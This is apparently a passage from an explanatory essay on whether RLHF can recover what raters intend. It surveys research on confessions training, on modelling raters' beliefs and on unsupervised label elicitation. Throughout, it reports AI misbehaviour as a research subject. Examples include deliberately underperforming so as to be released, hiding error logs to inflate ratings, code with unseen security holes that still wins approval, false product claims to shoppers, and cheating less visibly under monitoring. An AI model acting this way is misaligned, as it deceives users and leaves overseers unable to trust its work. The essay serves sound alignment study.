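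Barak and colleagues later compared reports from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which a model may deliberately do badly because a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers in this test but left out the reason. A fixed set of questions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, though a model's ordinary written reasoning might reveal them.

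Confessions support the claim that training can get a model to use its knowledge of intent, at least in a report. They don't make the answer itself follow that intent, and OpenAI presents them as a way to find misbehaviour, not to prevent it. Developers can't deduct points for what a model confesses without weakening its incentive to confess. METR similarly warns that penalising cheats that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat less visibly. It suggests fixing the scorer instead, so that the exploit no longer raises the score.

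## What a model of the rater must contain to recover intent from approval

A confession draws on what a model knows about its own work, but developers could also use what it knows about the person judging that work. Suppose our reviewer is given three versions of the file function. One works, one crashes on the reviewer's first test, and one lets outside files through by way of /safedir_old without the reviewer noticing. The reviewer scores them 1, 0 and 1. Developers who want to correct approval instead of discarding it would try to infer from these scores what the reviewer wanted.

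Predicting the scores more accurately would not recover the reviewer's intent. A reward model that predicted the reviewer's scores perfectly would also output 1, 0 and 1, so the assistant would get the same reward for the version with the hole as for the sound one.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He thought that even then, finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants remained a wide open problem. The table predicts the person perfectly, but an AI built from it could only imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better, the AI needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano called that account "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't identify the right account, because one that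 confuses wishes with mistakes can predict behaviour just as well as a correct one.

In narrow domains, it may be enough to assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip at random. Christiano thought this crude model of error could work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The file function is also a narrow task, but the reviewer's mistake follows a pattern, so treating it as a random slip would not correct for it.

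### Two raters behind the same scores

The scores 1, 0 and 1 fit at least two very different people:

| Version of the function | Score | Value to an informed rater who likes unseen failures | Value to a deceived rater who wants working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails visibly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails unseen | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The informed rater knows about the hole and likes it, perhaps because another program needs to read /safedir_old. The deceived rater scores the function believing it has no hole. A thousand more scores of the same kinds would fit both raters equally well.

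Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They described a person by a reward function R, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and false belief along the way. If π is the person's behaviour in all situations, then

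p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner produces the person's policy π, because a planner can be defined to produce π whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any set of wishes. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because π already covers every situation.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails here too. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying p to R produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations are hardly any longer: the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, wants exactly what they do and so never makes a mistake, or wants the opposite of everything they do and so always fails.

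A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to describe each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that this makes sensible explanations longer than the absurd ones, but didn't prove it. They showed that every sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, which reverses both the wishes and the planner. In our example, the mirror image is a reviewer who wants code that crashes but reliably gives it low scores.

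People infer one another's wishes from mistaken behaviour every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. They saw "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be sufficient, given enough data. For example, Tan, Mann and colleagues assumed in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people plan for a while, act, and then plan again. They built this assumption into a system designed to infer goals even from actions that ended in failure.

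A language model might supply many of the shared assumptions, because its training text is full of people explaining what somebody meant and where they went wrong. Developers would then trust judgments that no record of behaviour can confirm, but people do the same whenever they interpret one another.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A false belief about a particular output is easier to model than human irrationality in general. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters whose only handicap is missing information, such as ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. Let s be what really happened and o the part the rater saw. G(s) is what s is really worth to the rater, and B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing o. To the rater, the work then appears to be worth

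V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. The rater's choices depend on V in the same way that the formula for reward models makes choices depend on scores. Ordinary RLHF treats the choices as if they depended on G. It therefore trains the assistant to make its work look valuable to someone with the rater's beliefs.

Lang and colleagues identified two faults that can result. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages in the log, which is all the user sees. If the log is empty, the user thinks that the assistant either never tried the installation or failed and hid the errors. A trusting user considers hidden errors unlikely and prefers an empty log to an error message, so the assistant learns in training to hide errors, a fault they call deceptive inflation.

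Too much suspicion causes the opposite fault, overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious user assumes the assistant skipped the work. The assistant learns to prove it did the job by printing a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any assistant that looks best to the rater but isn't must have at least one of these faults, compared with an assistant that is best but doesn't look it.

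Lang and colleagues then supposed that developers know the rater's beliefs exactly. In four small tests with a simulated user, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that took the user's beliefs into account found it in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages. The user's choices reveal only the average value of those two cases, so a reward function that favours suppression fits the choices as well as one that penalises it. The same ambiguity was present in one of the three successful tests, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

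Knowing what the rater believes can therefore still leave several possible intents. Lang and colleagues also constructed a case where acting on one of these intents would be worse than taking the ratings at face value.

### Values applied to what the rater believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assumed that people think in features, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole, because it is unrealistic to suppose that raters assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. They illustrated the idea with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered in front of the ball instead, and people watching the video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. If developers know what the viewers believed, they can treat the approval as evidence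 that grasping is good and reward actual grasping from then on.

For each output, let λᵢ be how strongly feature i is really present, εᵢ how strongly the rater believes it is present, and rᵢ how much the rater values it. Then

true value = Σ λᵢ × rᵢ

rating = Σ εᵢ × rᵢ

The values r are the same in both sums. Developers who know ε can work out r from the rater's ratings, then combine it with the facts from λ to get the true value.

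This succeeds if the ratings leave only one possible true value for each output. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the changes to r that would alter some true value but leave every rating the same. There is no ambiguity if developers can build the real features of every possible output by adding and subtracting multiples of the features that the rater believed were in the rated outputs.

Suppose developers learn that our reviewer was deceived and believed that the version with the hole worked. Whether this settles what the reviewer wants depends on which features the reviewer values:

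| Features the rater values | What the scores reveal | Value of the unseen failure |
|---|---|---|
| Works; fails visibly; fails unseen | Works = 1; fails visibly = 0 | Could be anything |
| Works; fails | Works = 1; fails = 0 | 0 |
| Works; fails; crashes | Works = 1; fails + crashes = 0 | Could be anything |

If an unseen failure counts as a separate feature from a visible one, the scores contain no information about its value, because the reviewer never believed one was present. A deceived reviewer might have liked the failure had they known about it. If the reviewer instead values every failure at 0, the score for the visible failure also gives the value of the unseen one, and the developers can correct the third score from 1 to 0.

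A shared feature is necessary in this example, but the last row of the table shows that it isn't always enough. The visible failure also crashed, and the reviewer may have marked it down only for crashing. If failing were worth 1 and crashing −1, the reviewer's scores would be the same, and code that failed quietly would be worth as much as code that worked.

One more rating can resolve this, as Lang and Forré showed with a very similar case. Their code reviewer cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses the hole in one of them. Since the reviewer never believes there is a hole, a reward function that gives extra reward for holes fits the ratings perfectly. The ambiguity disappeared when Lang and Forré added a fifth piece of code with a hole that the reviewer notices.

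Suppose the reviewer gives the code with the missed hole a rating of 1, believing that it is valid and has no other relevant feature. Validity is then worth 1. If the reviewer gives −2 to other valid code after noticing a hole in it, a hole must be worth −3. The developers can then correct the first rating from 1 to −2. The reviewer doesn't have to find the missed hole, but must have noticed and rated a hole in some other code. In the file example, catching one function that fails without crashing would allow the same correction.

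Prior knowledge of people's values can also replace some ratings. In another of their examples, Lang and Forré infer which features a child likes in stories. They need four ratings if they know nothing about the child's taste, but only three if they already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons equally strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this kind of assumption was unavoidable.

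### When nobody has the exact list of features

No developer has a complete list of what a reviewer cares about. Lang and Forré proved that a different list can work if it covers the real one, meaning that whatever the reviewer's values are, developers can assign values to the features on their own list that give the same ratings and the same true values. If a covering list leaves no ambiguity about the true values, it leads to the right ones.

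Making a model of the rater cover more possibilities can increase the ambiguity but never reduce it. A model that treats "works", "fails visibly" and "fails unseen" as separate features covers a reviewer who cares only whether something works, since developers could give both failures the same value. But it also allows the failures to have different values, and the scores can't rule that out.

Lang and Forré suggested using a capable language model's activations as the covering list. One set, from the model reading the output with its full understanding, would represent what is really there, and a second would represent what the rater believes is there. Developers would fit a simple formula that predicts the ratings from the second set, then apply it to the first to score outputs for training.

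A model of the rater is easiest to build when the rater's only limitation is missing information. While the reward model learns to predict ratings, developers can show it only what the rater saw, then give it the full record when it scores the assistant. This is a small change to ordinary RLHF, where the reward model may receive details the rater never saw and learn to reward them.

Our reviewer saw all the code but misunderstood it, so hiding information from the model would not reproduce the mistake. For such cases, Lang and Forré proposed asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier version of it that might have the same blind spots. They did not test any of their proposal, and they called this part the most speculative. A model that imitates the reviewer in words may still represent the hole in the code in its activations, which would then not match the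 reviewer's beliefs. Models trained to give wrong answers still represented the right ones in this way.

The model's own beliefs about the output must be accurate too. If developers can't tell from the activations that the function opens /safedir_old, they have nothing to correct. Correction therefore requires a reliable way to read what the model knows about the output, but not what it knows about people's values.

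### What would have to be true, and the evidence for it

A richer model of the rater would close the gap between approval and intent under four conditions:

1. The belief model describes what the rater thought, at least approximately.
2. The rater's values carry over to cases that the rater never recognises.
3. The rater has a definite intent to recover.
4. Training rewards the inferred intent and not the verdict.

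There is good evidence that raters' beliefs affect their ratings, but much less that developers can model those beliefs accurately. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car. Both videos showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The group that saw the crash preferred the cautious driving more often.

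The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no introductory video. The comparison also used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, what people believed about the car influenced their judgments of the same driving. These beliefs concerned what the car might do next, so a model of the rater that included only beliefs about past events would omit them.

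In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid beside a cliff, using preferences from artificial raters. An agent that never moved at random earned an average return of 7.9 when the raters knew this and 1.7 when they assumed that it moved at random 30 percent of the time. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but when the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time, raters who thought it never did so trained it better than raters who knew the correct rate.

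A belief model doesn't have to be perfect. Lang and colleagues proved that if the ratings leave no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The guarantee weakens as the ratings get closer to ambiguous. The label-correcting method that AI agents devised for Wen, Qiu and colleagues is also somewhat encouraging, but it estimated a small model's errors, so it is weak evidence of how well developers can predict a human reviewer's beliefs.

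Carrying a rater's values over to faults they miss is plausible when people sometimes notice the same kind of fault. A reviewer who marks down the holes they find would presumably mark down the ones they miss if they noticed them. It is much harder for a fault that no rater ever recognises, because no rating contains information about it. Lang and Forré accept this limit and require that the rater sometimes believes each possible bad feature is present in an output.

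People can recognise more faults in a model's advice when developers show them its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) with chatbots that advised shoppers. A larger language model played the shoppers and gave the feedback. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the three available products only by asking the chatbot. The utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price.

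When the simulated shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while their real utility fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. In the other version, the shopper made a decision and saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback. Satisfaction and utility then rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the products qualified. Liang and colleagues also report that this delayed feedback improved both in a study with human participants.

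This approach makes the rater's beliefs more accurate, so developers have less to infer about them. It works only if the simulation covers the consequences that matter and doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the user. In the file function example, the reviewer would discover the hole if the simulation tried to open a file in /safedir_old, but would remain just as mistaken if it opened only files in /safedir.

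The condition that the rater has a definite intent has the least support from experiments, because researchers who simulate raters give them definite values from the start. Real people may not have definite values. For example, /safedir might contain a shortcut to a file elsewhere on the disk. The person who asked for the function may never have thought about shortcuts, and might answer differently depending on how someone asked about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of survey questions changes how people describe their values. Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question of what a person really wants is badly defined than to answer it.

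This problem may be manageable for small tasks. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that when a preference is unclear, an AI could preserve the person's ability to choose, even if that means satisfying the preference less well. The assistant could block the shortcut, tell the user, and let them decide. This approach helps less with designing a city, where many preferences are unclear and it may be impossible to leave every option open.

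The last condition is that developers use the model of the rater to infer intent. If they use it only to predict verdicts more accurately, the reward for exploiting the rater's mistakes just becomes more precise. Inferring intent changes which output earns more reward. In small tests, Lang and colleagues kept the simulated user and its choices the same and changed only how those choices were interpreted. That was enough to produce the best behaviour in cases where ordinary RLHF had missed it.

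Those tests had only a few possible actions. A capable assistant in training would try far more, and Lang and Forré warn that it may reach outputs where a seemingly accurate inferred reward is wrong. If the belief model regularly misjudges some recognisable kind of case, the assistant can learn to exploit that error just as it would have exploited the reviewer's. For example, if the belief model represents reviewers as never checking how a program handles shortcuts, it would discount a reviewer's deliberate low score for code that mishandles them, and the assistant would have no reason to stop writing such code.

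## Whether self-generated labels find the truth or the most salient pattern

Developers who model the reviewer still rely on the reviewer's verdict and may misjudge the reviewer. Training on the model's own labels removes that reliance, but the labels may apply a different concept from the one the developers asked for. In the file example, labels for code a reviewer would accept, or just for short functions, would be as consistent with one another as labels for secure code. Which concept the model applies depends largely on salience, meaning how readily it picks out a feature without being told to.

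Most of the evidence concerns Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that predict one another.

### Scores against the answer key

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three public benchmarks. In GSM8K, which uses school mathematics problems, the model judges whether a worked solution is right. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless. ICM labelled between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples for each benchmark, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the labels. For comparison, they trained the same models on either golden labels or ordinary human labels, and also on labels from GPT-4o. Golden labels are a benchmark's own reference answers. They repeated these comparisons on the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

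| Task | ICM's labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% | |

On mathematics and misconceptions, ICM came within about a point of the answer key. Without any labels, the base models had done little better than guessing. To test whether the models simply tolerate bad labels, Wen and colleagues also tried labels as accurate as ICM's but with random errors. These worked much worse.

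The gender task is the clearest evidence that ICM can go beyond human judgment. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the right answer doesn't depend on what an annotator thinks. The annotators were right on 60 percent of the test pairs but only 53.8 percent of the training pairs.

ICM did no better than random guessing on the poem task, where the hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun. The search still produced labels, which presumably followed a more common idea of what makes a poem good.

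### Two results that measure approval

The helpfulness result doesn't show that ICM went beyond human approval. In the Alpaca test set, the right answer was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from a single annotator. A score of 68.0 percent therefore means that the model predicted the majority vote somewhat better than a model trained on single votes did. If most of the voters missed a security hole, a model that detected it would be marked wrong.

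Wen and colleagues' test of the assistant they trained from Claude 4 Sonnet has the same limitation. Both it and a counterpart trained on human labels answered the prompts in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the answers. A reward model predicts verdicts, so it can give a high score to an answer with an error it overlooks. The two assistants' similar average scores suggest that developers could reproduce much of their usual training signal with far fewer human labels, but they don't show how often either assistant was right.

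Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly on RewardBench. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 unlabelled pairs, ICM's reward model had an average accuracy of 79 percent. That was 6 percent better than a reward model trained on 512 human labels, but worse than one trained on 5,000. The larger set of human labels was especially useful on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where it gave 66 percent accuracy while most of the other reward models were close to chance, so good human labels still contained information that ICM's search had not found.

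### Simpler methods come close

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined how much of ICM's success depends on its elaborate search. They used the same datasets but replaced the search with steps that need less compute.

The crudest approach was to put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. On Alpaca, one such example brought the model's accuracy within one percentage point of its accuracy with golden labels. Four examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Since random labels contain no information about the right answers, the examples must have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of task it was doing.

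Random labels were less useful after that, reaching about 61 percent on GSM8K, while golden labels in the prompt reached about 68. To close the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the example labels for the next. They also fine-tuned the model on its own first guesses after removing contradictions. This almost matched golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

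ICM's high score on TruthfulQA may also be partly due to the answer key. The consistency rule for that dataset links answers according to whether the key marks them alike. If the model labels one answer false with high confidence, the rule can make it reject others for which its confidence was low. Shrivastava and colleagues think this leakage may have inflated the results for ICM and for their own consistency methods.

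Golden labels regained their advantage when there were more of them. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. Training on the full sets with golden labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. The simple methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM on the larger sets, so it might have done better. But their results make the original comparison less impressive, because a few thousand golden labels had not brought out the models' full ability.

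They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. When they ran the published code on 256 Alpaca examples, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled the whole batch. On the gender task, accuracy reached about 65 percent, then drifted down to 60. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems. However, a member of the original team had independently reproduced the findings with different code and the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method evidently can work, but its success may depend on details nobody has identified.

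One such detail may be a space at the end of the original prompts. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so when a prompt already ends in a space, they tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base model was right about 75 percent of the time with no examples, compared with about 65 percent in the original paper. They suspect that differences in the prompt explain part of the gap. Golden labels in the prompt gave about 78 percent, which leaves only about three points for any method to gain. The model still beats the annotators easily, but less of its advantage comes from ICM.

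### Consistency doesn't single out truth

Well before ICM, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) warned about this kind of method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They examined CCS, which looks for truth in activations by requiring a statement and its negation to have opposite values, and proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet this requirement.

The proof takes one line. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature could be whether a reviewer would approve the code, or whether the code has more than 50 lines. Now suppose a probe gives the "Yes" statement the value h and the "No" statement the value 1 − h. The CCS loss is then

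[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The left-hand term is h − h, which is zero, and the other term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. So the probe has a loss of zero even though it contains no information about whether the answer is true. The theorem doesn't show which probe CCS will find. That depends on which features stand out in the activations.

To see which features those were, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts. In one test, models judged whether film reviews were positive, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to identify the random word perfectly. In another test, the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. A probe trained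 on correct labels continued to work well, so the models still encoded whether the review was positive.

A subtler experiment more closely resembles the case of a reviewer with a blind spot. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text to be judged. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, got the company texts wrong as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods were mostly accurate in this test.

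Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probes in the film-review test might have detected something cruder than an opinion, such as whether the same word appeared twice. But they expected better methods to have the same problem, because a model that predicts internet text needs to represent what many kinds of people believe, and a person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth is.

Wen and colleagues present ICM's requirement that labels predict one another as an answer to this criticism. The requirement does rule out labelling examples by a random word if the model can't work out that rule from the examples. But once a model knows what Alice tends to think, her opinions can predict one another too.

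### When another feature is more salient

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this family of methods under less convenient conditions. Using Llama 3.1 models, they tested prompting, CCS and other probes, including probes trained on correct labels for an easy task. They replaced ICM with bootstrapped prompting, which had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

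In the first test, the model saw one right and one wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. The prompt also included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy, and when the researchers changed its tense, most stayed within 2. Of these distractions, the methods were evidently most vulnerable to an authority's opinion, which also matters most if the aim is to escape human mistakes.

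One dataset already contained a distraction, political leaning. Its statements came from a political fact-checking website and were labelled by both accuracy and political leaning. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was politically left-wing. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, except for some probes that combined many directions in the activations.

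A dataset of online comments gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception. This counts in ICM's favour because bootstrapped prompting is the most similar method in the study, but it had failed on the political statements, like most of the others. Supporters of elicitation see naming the concept clearly as the developer's main task, but this was often not enough to get the model to apply the concept.

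### When nearly all the examples are acceptable

Standard benchmarks usually contain roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but dangerous cases are probably rare in the code that reaches a reviewer.

Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands. GPT-4o mini wrote some sequences to carry out an administrator's task and others to download and run dummy malware while appearing to do the task. Each method scored the sequences and was judged by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen safe sequence higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

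When the training examples were 99 or 100 percent safe, only the probe trained on an easy task with known answers, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the eight-billion-parameter model. The balance of the command data couldn't affect this probe because it never trained on that data. The unsupervised methods had already done poorly with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers' summary, attributes their poor performance partly to more salient features such as length.

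The mathematics results were less consistent with the theory. If every solution in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" statements are true, so when CCS subtracts their average activation, it should remove the signal for truth along with the word "Yes". CCS did get much worse in that case. By the same reasoning, it should also get worse when every solution is wrong, but it then did as well as with balanced data, or better. Imbalance is therefore a risk, but its effects are hard to predict from theory.

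### When a question has no correct answer

Some requests have no correct answer, or none that the model can work out. A useful method would give such cases middling scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. They compared the spread of the two sets of scores:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

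G is the set of scores for mathematics, and P is the set for politics. Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and μ is the average. If a method confidently separates right from wrong mathematics but gives every political opinion the same middling score, relative confidence approaches 1. Relative confidence is 0.5 if the two sets of scores look alike.

Every method that used no correct labels for this data had an AUROC below 0.6, even though some scored above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS largely learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Training an assistant on those labels would teach it to treat one side's opinions as facts.

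Moral questions can raise the same difficulty. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments and noted that competing moral frameworks make reference answers hard to construct. Agreement with a moral benchmark may only show that the model shares the values of the people who labelled the benchmark.

### Two attempted remedies

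Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first combined unsupervised training, to find prominent concepts in the hard data, with correct labels for an easy task, to help exclude the wrong concepts. The second combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some of them tracked the truth even if the most prominent direction did not. They weighted each probe either by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy task.

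Combining probes based on the main directions of variation made it possible to track factual correctness on the political statements, but it didn't solve the problem with online comments. On the command sequences with few or no malicious examples, neither remedy scored above 0.75, so adding unsupervised training to the easy labels did worse than using the easy labels alone, which scored 0.87. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, both remedies stayed below 0.6 in relative confidence.

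These tests don't rule out better methods. Canavan and colleagues left out fine-tuning, models that reason before answering, and methods from weak-to-strong generalization. Mixing school mathematics with political opinions is also artificial. But they gave the unsupervised probe an advantage by using correct answers to decide which side of it meant "true".

### Whether the model's knowledge excludes false but coherent labels

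The fullest theoretical defence of these methods comes from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, adding one answer at a time:

χ = Σ log₂ p(answer i | the answers before it)

ICM uses a closely related score, in which each label depends on all the others. Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers by repeatedly picking one question and drawing a new answer to it while holding the others fixed. This works for free-form answers as well as True and False.

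Their example about sauces shows how coherence differs from popularity. Suppose 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent split equally among four combinations of other sauces, 17.5 percent each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35 percent to 30, and ketchup beats mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. If the answers were beliefs about the world instead of tastes, a consistent minority view could win in the same way, whether or not it was true.

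Qiu and colleagues answer this objection by noting that the search starts from a model pretrained on a vast amount of factual text. Conspiracy theories contradict much of that text, so they should have low coherence from the start, and models that reason better should also find the less obvious contradictions. They concede that this may not be enough to single out one set of answers.

Their mathematics also shows how much depends on the starting model. For a version of the method that fits N known labels as well as maximizing coherence, they prove that, with probability 1 − δ,

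accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ(true answers) + log₂ e

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With 2,000 known labels and a δ of 0.05, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 67 percent if the model gives the complete set of true answers a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (so χ is −50). If that probability is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the formula guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on the model already giving the true answers enough probability. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for coherence used without the known labels.

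Their reply works better against falsehoods that the training text contradicts than against labels that answer a different question from the intended one. "A reviewer would accept this code" can be true of a function with a security hole, so a model could label a whole dataset by that standard without contradicting anything it has read.

The experimental results are somewhat encouraging. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable groups of about five related solutions were together than separately, and the honest solutions scored higher. They suggest that a deceptive solution has to leave out facts that would expose it, and so fits poorly with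 related solutions. They haven't shown that this measure would still favour honest solutions against a model trained to deceive.

In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter model answered batches of 100 GSM8K questions and revised its answers for 40 rounds. Average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent, and accuracy on separate questions rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent. Individual runs peaked at 45.9 percent on average, usually about halfway through. Some of the difference between the peak and the final score is luck, because the peak is the best of many noisy readings. But Qiu and colleagues also saw text become unnatural after many rounds. They recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to decline, which a developer needs some outside measure to detect.

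The researchers also compared base models, chat models and reasoning models as sources of coherence. As the models grew, coherence under the base models became the best guide to what the researchers call truthfulness, and coherence under the chat models became the worst. However, they measured truthfulness by the LMArena ratings that eight chatbots received, which come from visitors' votes, so this result is about human approval.

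### Failures that nobody would notice

A developer without the correct labels has few ways to detect these problems. The search's score only measures how well the labels fit together, and labels based on a professor's opinion can also fit together well. A method's confidence is a poor guide when it is about as high for political opinions as for arithmetic. A developer who tested the probes that copied Alice only on cases people understand could have approved them, provided the tests left out the companies. Shrivastava and colleagues could see their search collapse only because they had the correct labels. They did not report the accuracy from before the collapse as the method's result, because a developer without those labels would not have known when to stop.

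Good benchmark scores don't remove the risk if real tasks contain distractions that the benchmarks lack. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test the detector on the cases that matter, so it might appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

Some checks don't require knowing the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues propose adding irrelevant features to prompts to see whether a method follows them. For the file function, developers could attach a note of approval to randomly chosen functions. If the labels followed the notes, the method would be tracking the reviewer. Developers could also reword the prompt and see whether the labels change. On TruthfulQA, telling a model to interpret questions literally made the probes more accurate, although the true answers were the same.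 But these checks catch only distractions someone has thought of, and even without a note in the prompt, a model can predict what a reviewer would miss.

After Shrivastava and colleagues published their results, a reader worried that developers would add just enough training data to pass the latest stress tests and then deploy the method. One of the researchers replied that solving 90 percent of the problem could still be valuable, as long as the method also worked on new tests that other people built and didn't exploit differences between the tests and real use.

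## What happens when a model is rewarded by its own verdicts

Internal Coherence Maximization labels existing cases, so a blind spot in the model's judgment affects only the relevant cases in the dataset. In self-reward training, the model keeps writing new answers, and its verdicts on each batch influence what it writes next. Answers it overrates become more common, so an initially rare error can end up in most of the output.

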